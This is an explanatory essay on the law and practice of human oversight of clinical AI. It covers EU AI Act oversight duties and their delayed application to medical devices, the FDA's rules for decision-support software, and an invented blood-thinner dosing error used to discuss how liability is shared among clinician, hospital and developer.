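The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the Act's rule on human oversight, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the developer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
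- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is the "deployer". Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that tells a junior doctor to approve AI prescriptions but forbids her to change them would break this rule. A breach would be harder to prove if she could change them but had only 40 seconds for each, because Article 26 requires "necessary support" without mentioning time.

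Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate either. It requires the provider to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but unreliable advice still affected the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and not for clinical decisions such as a dose of chemotherapy.

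### When the rules apply to medical devices

These duties do not yet bind hospitals that use AI medical devices, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
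|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists separately, in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU product-safety law, including medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design hasn't changed |

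A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged 2027 device for years without these requirements applying. A public hospital would have to find out whether it counts as a public authority. A clinical AI device is generally classed as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it before sale, and many note-writing tools aren't medical devices.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers a wider range of AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

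The dates could still change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to introduce specific rules later. Parliament and the Council rejected the exemption in the Omnibus negotiations, and Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* concludes that it will not go ahead. But Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes the proposal as part of a separate revision of the device rules, so lawmakers could still consider it there. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit individual requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

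### The US test of independent review

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. A 2016 law excluded some decision support software from the definition, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exclusion.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a regulatory consultancy, gives the four conditions that exempt software must meet. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines, and it must support a health professional, not a patient. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

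To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how they built it and how well it performed in studies. The output should also flag anything unusual in the patient's data, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from ordinary clinical data may be exempt from regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is still regulated as a device. By the same reasoning, an urgent sepsis alert would probably be a device too. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision moved this point from one condition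 to another without changing the overall approach, and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

The revision relaxes the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider.

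The FDA's test depends on what the developer intended and what the software makes possible. A program can pass even if most doctors never open the explanation. Software that passes doesn't need FDA clearance as a device. Unless the hospital has tested it, a doctor's hurried review may be the only check on its advice before that advice affects the patient.

### A wrong dose of a blood thinner

In this invented case, a woman who weighs 80 kg comes to hospital with a blood clot in her leg. Doctors usually treat this with the blood thinner enoxaparin, at 1 mg per kg of body weight twice a day. Her kidneys are now failing, so she should receive that dose only once a day.

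The hospital's software finds the patient's kidney test from last year, when her kidneys were healthy, and recommends 80 mg twice a day, a daily total of 160 mg instead of 80 mg. The screen shows the dose and the words "kidney function: normal", but not the date of the test. A doctor with 60 recommendations to review that day approves it, and two days later the patient has a serious bleed.

Liability for medical harm usually depends on fault. Giorgetti and colleagues describe how a court typically decides, with help from medical experts, whether the clinician's care fell below the accepted standard. The patient also has to show that the mistake caused her injury. This can be difficult with a blood thinner, because some patients bleed even on the correct dose.

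Drabiak lists malpractice, lack of informed consent, corporate liability and product liability as possible grounds for a claim in the United States. In this case, the arguments might look like this:

| | Argument for responsibility | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | A competent doctor would have checked a recent kidney test before approving this drug | The screen gave a normal result without a date, and she had no reason to doubt it |
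| Hospital | It gave her too many recommendations to check and ignored earlier reports of old test results | It had tested the software and allowed enough time, but she skipped a required check |
| Developer | It let the software use a year-old test and hid the date | Its instructions required a test from the past 48 hours, and the hospital had switched off the warning for older ones |

Small changes to the facts could change who is held responsible. If this week's test result had been shown in red on the same screen, the doctor would be in a much weaker position. If the laboratory had sent the result to another patient's record, neither she nor the software could have used it, and the main fault might lie with the laboratory. The hospital therefore needs to keep a copy of what the doctor saw as well as the prescription she signed.

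More than one party can be liable. Suppose a court awards the patient $500,000 and finds the clinician 20% responsible, the hospital 50% and the developer 30%. In some legal systems, each would pay only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full amount from the hospital, which would then try to recover $250,000 from the other two.

### Settled law and proposals

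The AI Act and the US exclusion for decision support are law, although the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to medical devices yet. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers can use a different method if it still allows independent review. Malpractice law has a well-established requirement to prove fault, injury and a causal link. None of these sources includes a method for a court to divide responsibility into shares like 20%, 50% and 30%. Giorgetti and colleagues consider it unclear which factors should count and how much. The two lawsuits over the TruDi navigation system raise similar questions, but their claims are allegations, not court findings.

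To fill this gap, Giorgetti and colleagues propose that the law treat decision support as a decision-maker that works alongside the doctor, because it combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and can produce a finished recommendation. An X-ray machine, by contrast, only supplies information for the doctor to interpret. They conclude that it would often be unreasonable to place the whole burden on the doctor.

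In one example, a clinic buys accurate software, reduces its doctors to "controllers" of the output and then gives each of them more patients. The doctors have so little time that most accept the software's advice. If someone is hurt, the doctor may become what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who takes blame that belongs partly to the developer or to the hospital that designed the work. This argument is about fairness, and a court may still find that the doctor should have refused to sign.

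### The argument against the clinician as guarantor

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the software was right.

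Accepting bad advice can also lead to a lawsuit, but an unnecessary biopsy usually does much less harm than an untreated cancer, and nobody asks the specialist to justify agreeing with the software. Fear of liability may therefore make her less willing to override it, even when her own judgement is better.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that health services have shifted responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. This arrangement depends on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients while reliably finding and correcting the errors of complex software. The assumption matters most where nobody else has checked the software. Their examples are risk scores that hospitals develop themselves and general-purpose language models in primary care, both often unregulated.

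They slightly overstate official policy when they write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and override a system, which doesn't necessarily mean approving each output, and the FDA's condition is that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. Hospitals may still respond to both by asking doctors to sign off on every output.

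A *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to cursory approval, according to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026). The detection rates in earlier sections support the claim that review is unreliable, but they don't show that it is worthless.

### The reply that clinicians must keep authority

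Supporters of clinical oversight can answer that catching software errors is only part of a doctor's job. For example, a patient with a terminal illness may prefer to stop taking a blood thinner that software correctly recommends. Giorgetti and colleagues worry about liability, but they value human oversight because it keeps decisions in line with patients' preferences, which AI systems often overlook. Drabiak concludes that doctors must have final control because they owe patients legal and professional duties, such as confidentiality and reasonable care.

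EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, in which 99% of doctors said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The survey measures doctors' preferences, and they have an obvious interest in keeping that authority. The article also cites Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel, who argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse because AI alone could outperform doctors who use it.

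In some studies, AI beats doctors on reasoning tasks, but *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cautions that these studies don't cover the full range of clinical practice. Even if AI made better decisions alone, someone would still have to answer for its mistakes. Removing the doctor would leave that responsibility with the hospital and the developer.

### What the reviewer can see and has time to do

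The case of the woman with the blood clot tests both arguments. Her doctor might know that she is frail, has fallen twice and is afraid of bleeding, which could change whether they prescribe a blood thinner at all. But the doctor could know all this without knowing that the words "kidney function: normal" came from last year's test.

She could have opened the laboratory results herself, but she also had 59 other recommendations to review. At 40 seconds each, all 60 take 40 minutes. If properly checking a patient's weight, kidney test and other medicines takes three minutes, all 60 take three hours, and in 40 minutes she could check only 13. She could check the most dangerous drugs first, which would probably include this one, but then she would have to approve the other 47 recommendations without reading them or leave those patients waiting.

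Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They argue that a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The doctor had the authority and a way to intervene, since she could have changed the dose with a click. She lacked time, and she didn't know that the software accepted old tests.

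The objection to making her the guarantor is therefore convincing here. She should keep the power to reject the advice, as the reply says, but that need not make her responsible for faults she had no fair chance to find. The power should still carry some responsibility. If the hospital had given her three minutes and the screen had shown the date of the test, she would have had little excuse for approving the dose.

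The hospital and developer could also have prevented this error more easily than she could. Displaying the test date would have let her spot the problem in seconds, and software that blocked dose calculations from year-old tests would have prevented the error even if she noticed nothing. A rule that places all the blame on the last person to sign gives hospitals and developers less reason to make such changes.

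### How the public assigns blame

Hospitals may also keep a doctor involved to protect their reputation. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues studied how people judge a hospital after AI has contributed to an injury.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* connects the research to hospitals' legal risk and to how errors can damage patients' trust. The University of Cambridge suggests that the research could help hospitals introduce AI without losing patients' confidence. It may do so, although public blame is not the same as a court's finding of fault.

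Blame also doesn't measure safety. Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten dangerous doses a month, and the hospital adds a doctor who approves them all. The public may blame the hospital less for each injury because a doctor was involved, but all ten still reach patients. If the hospital instead added an automatic check that stopped eight, only two would reach patients, though the public might be angrier about those two because no doctor had looked at them.
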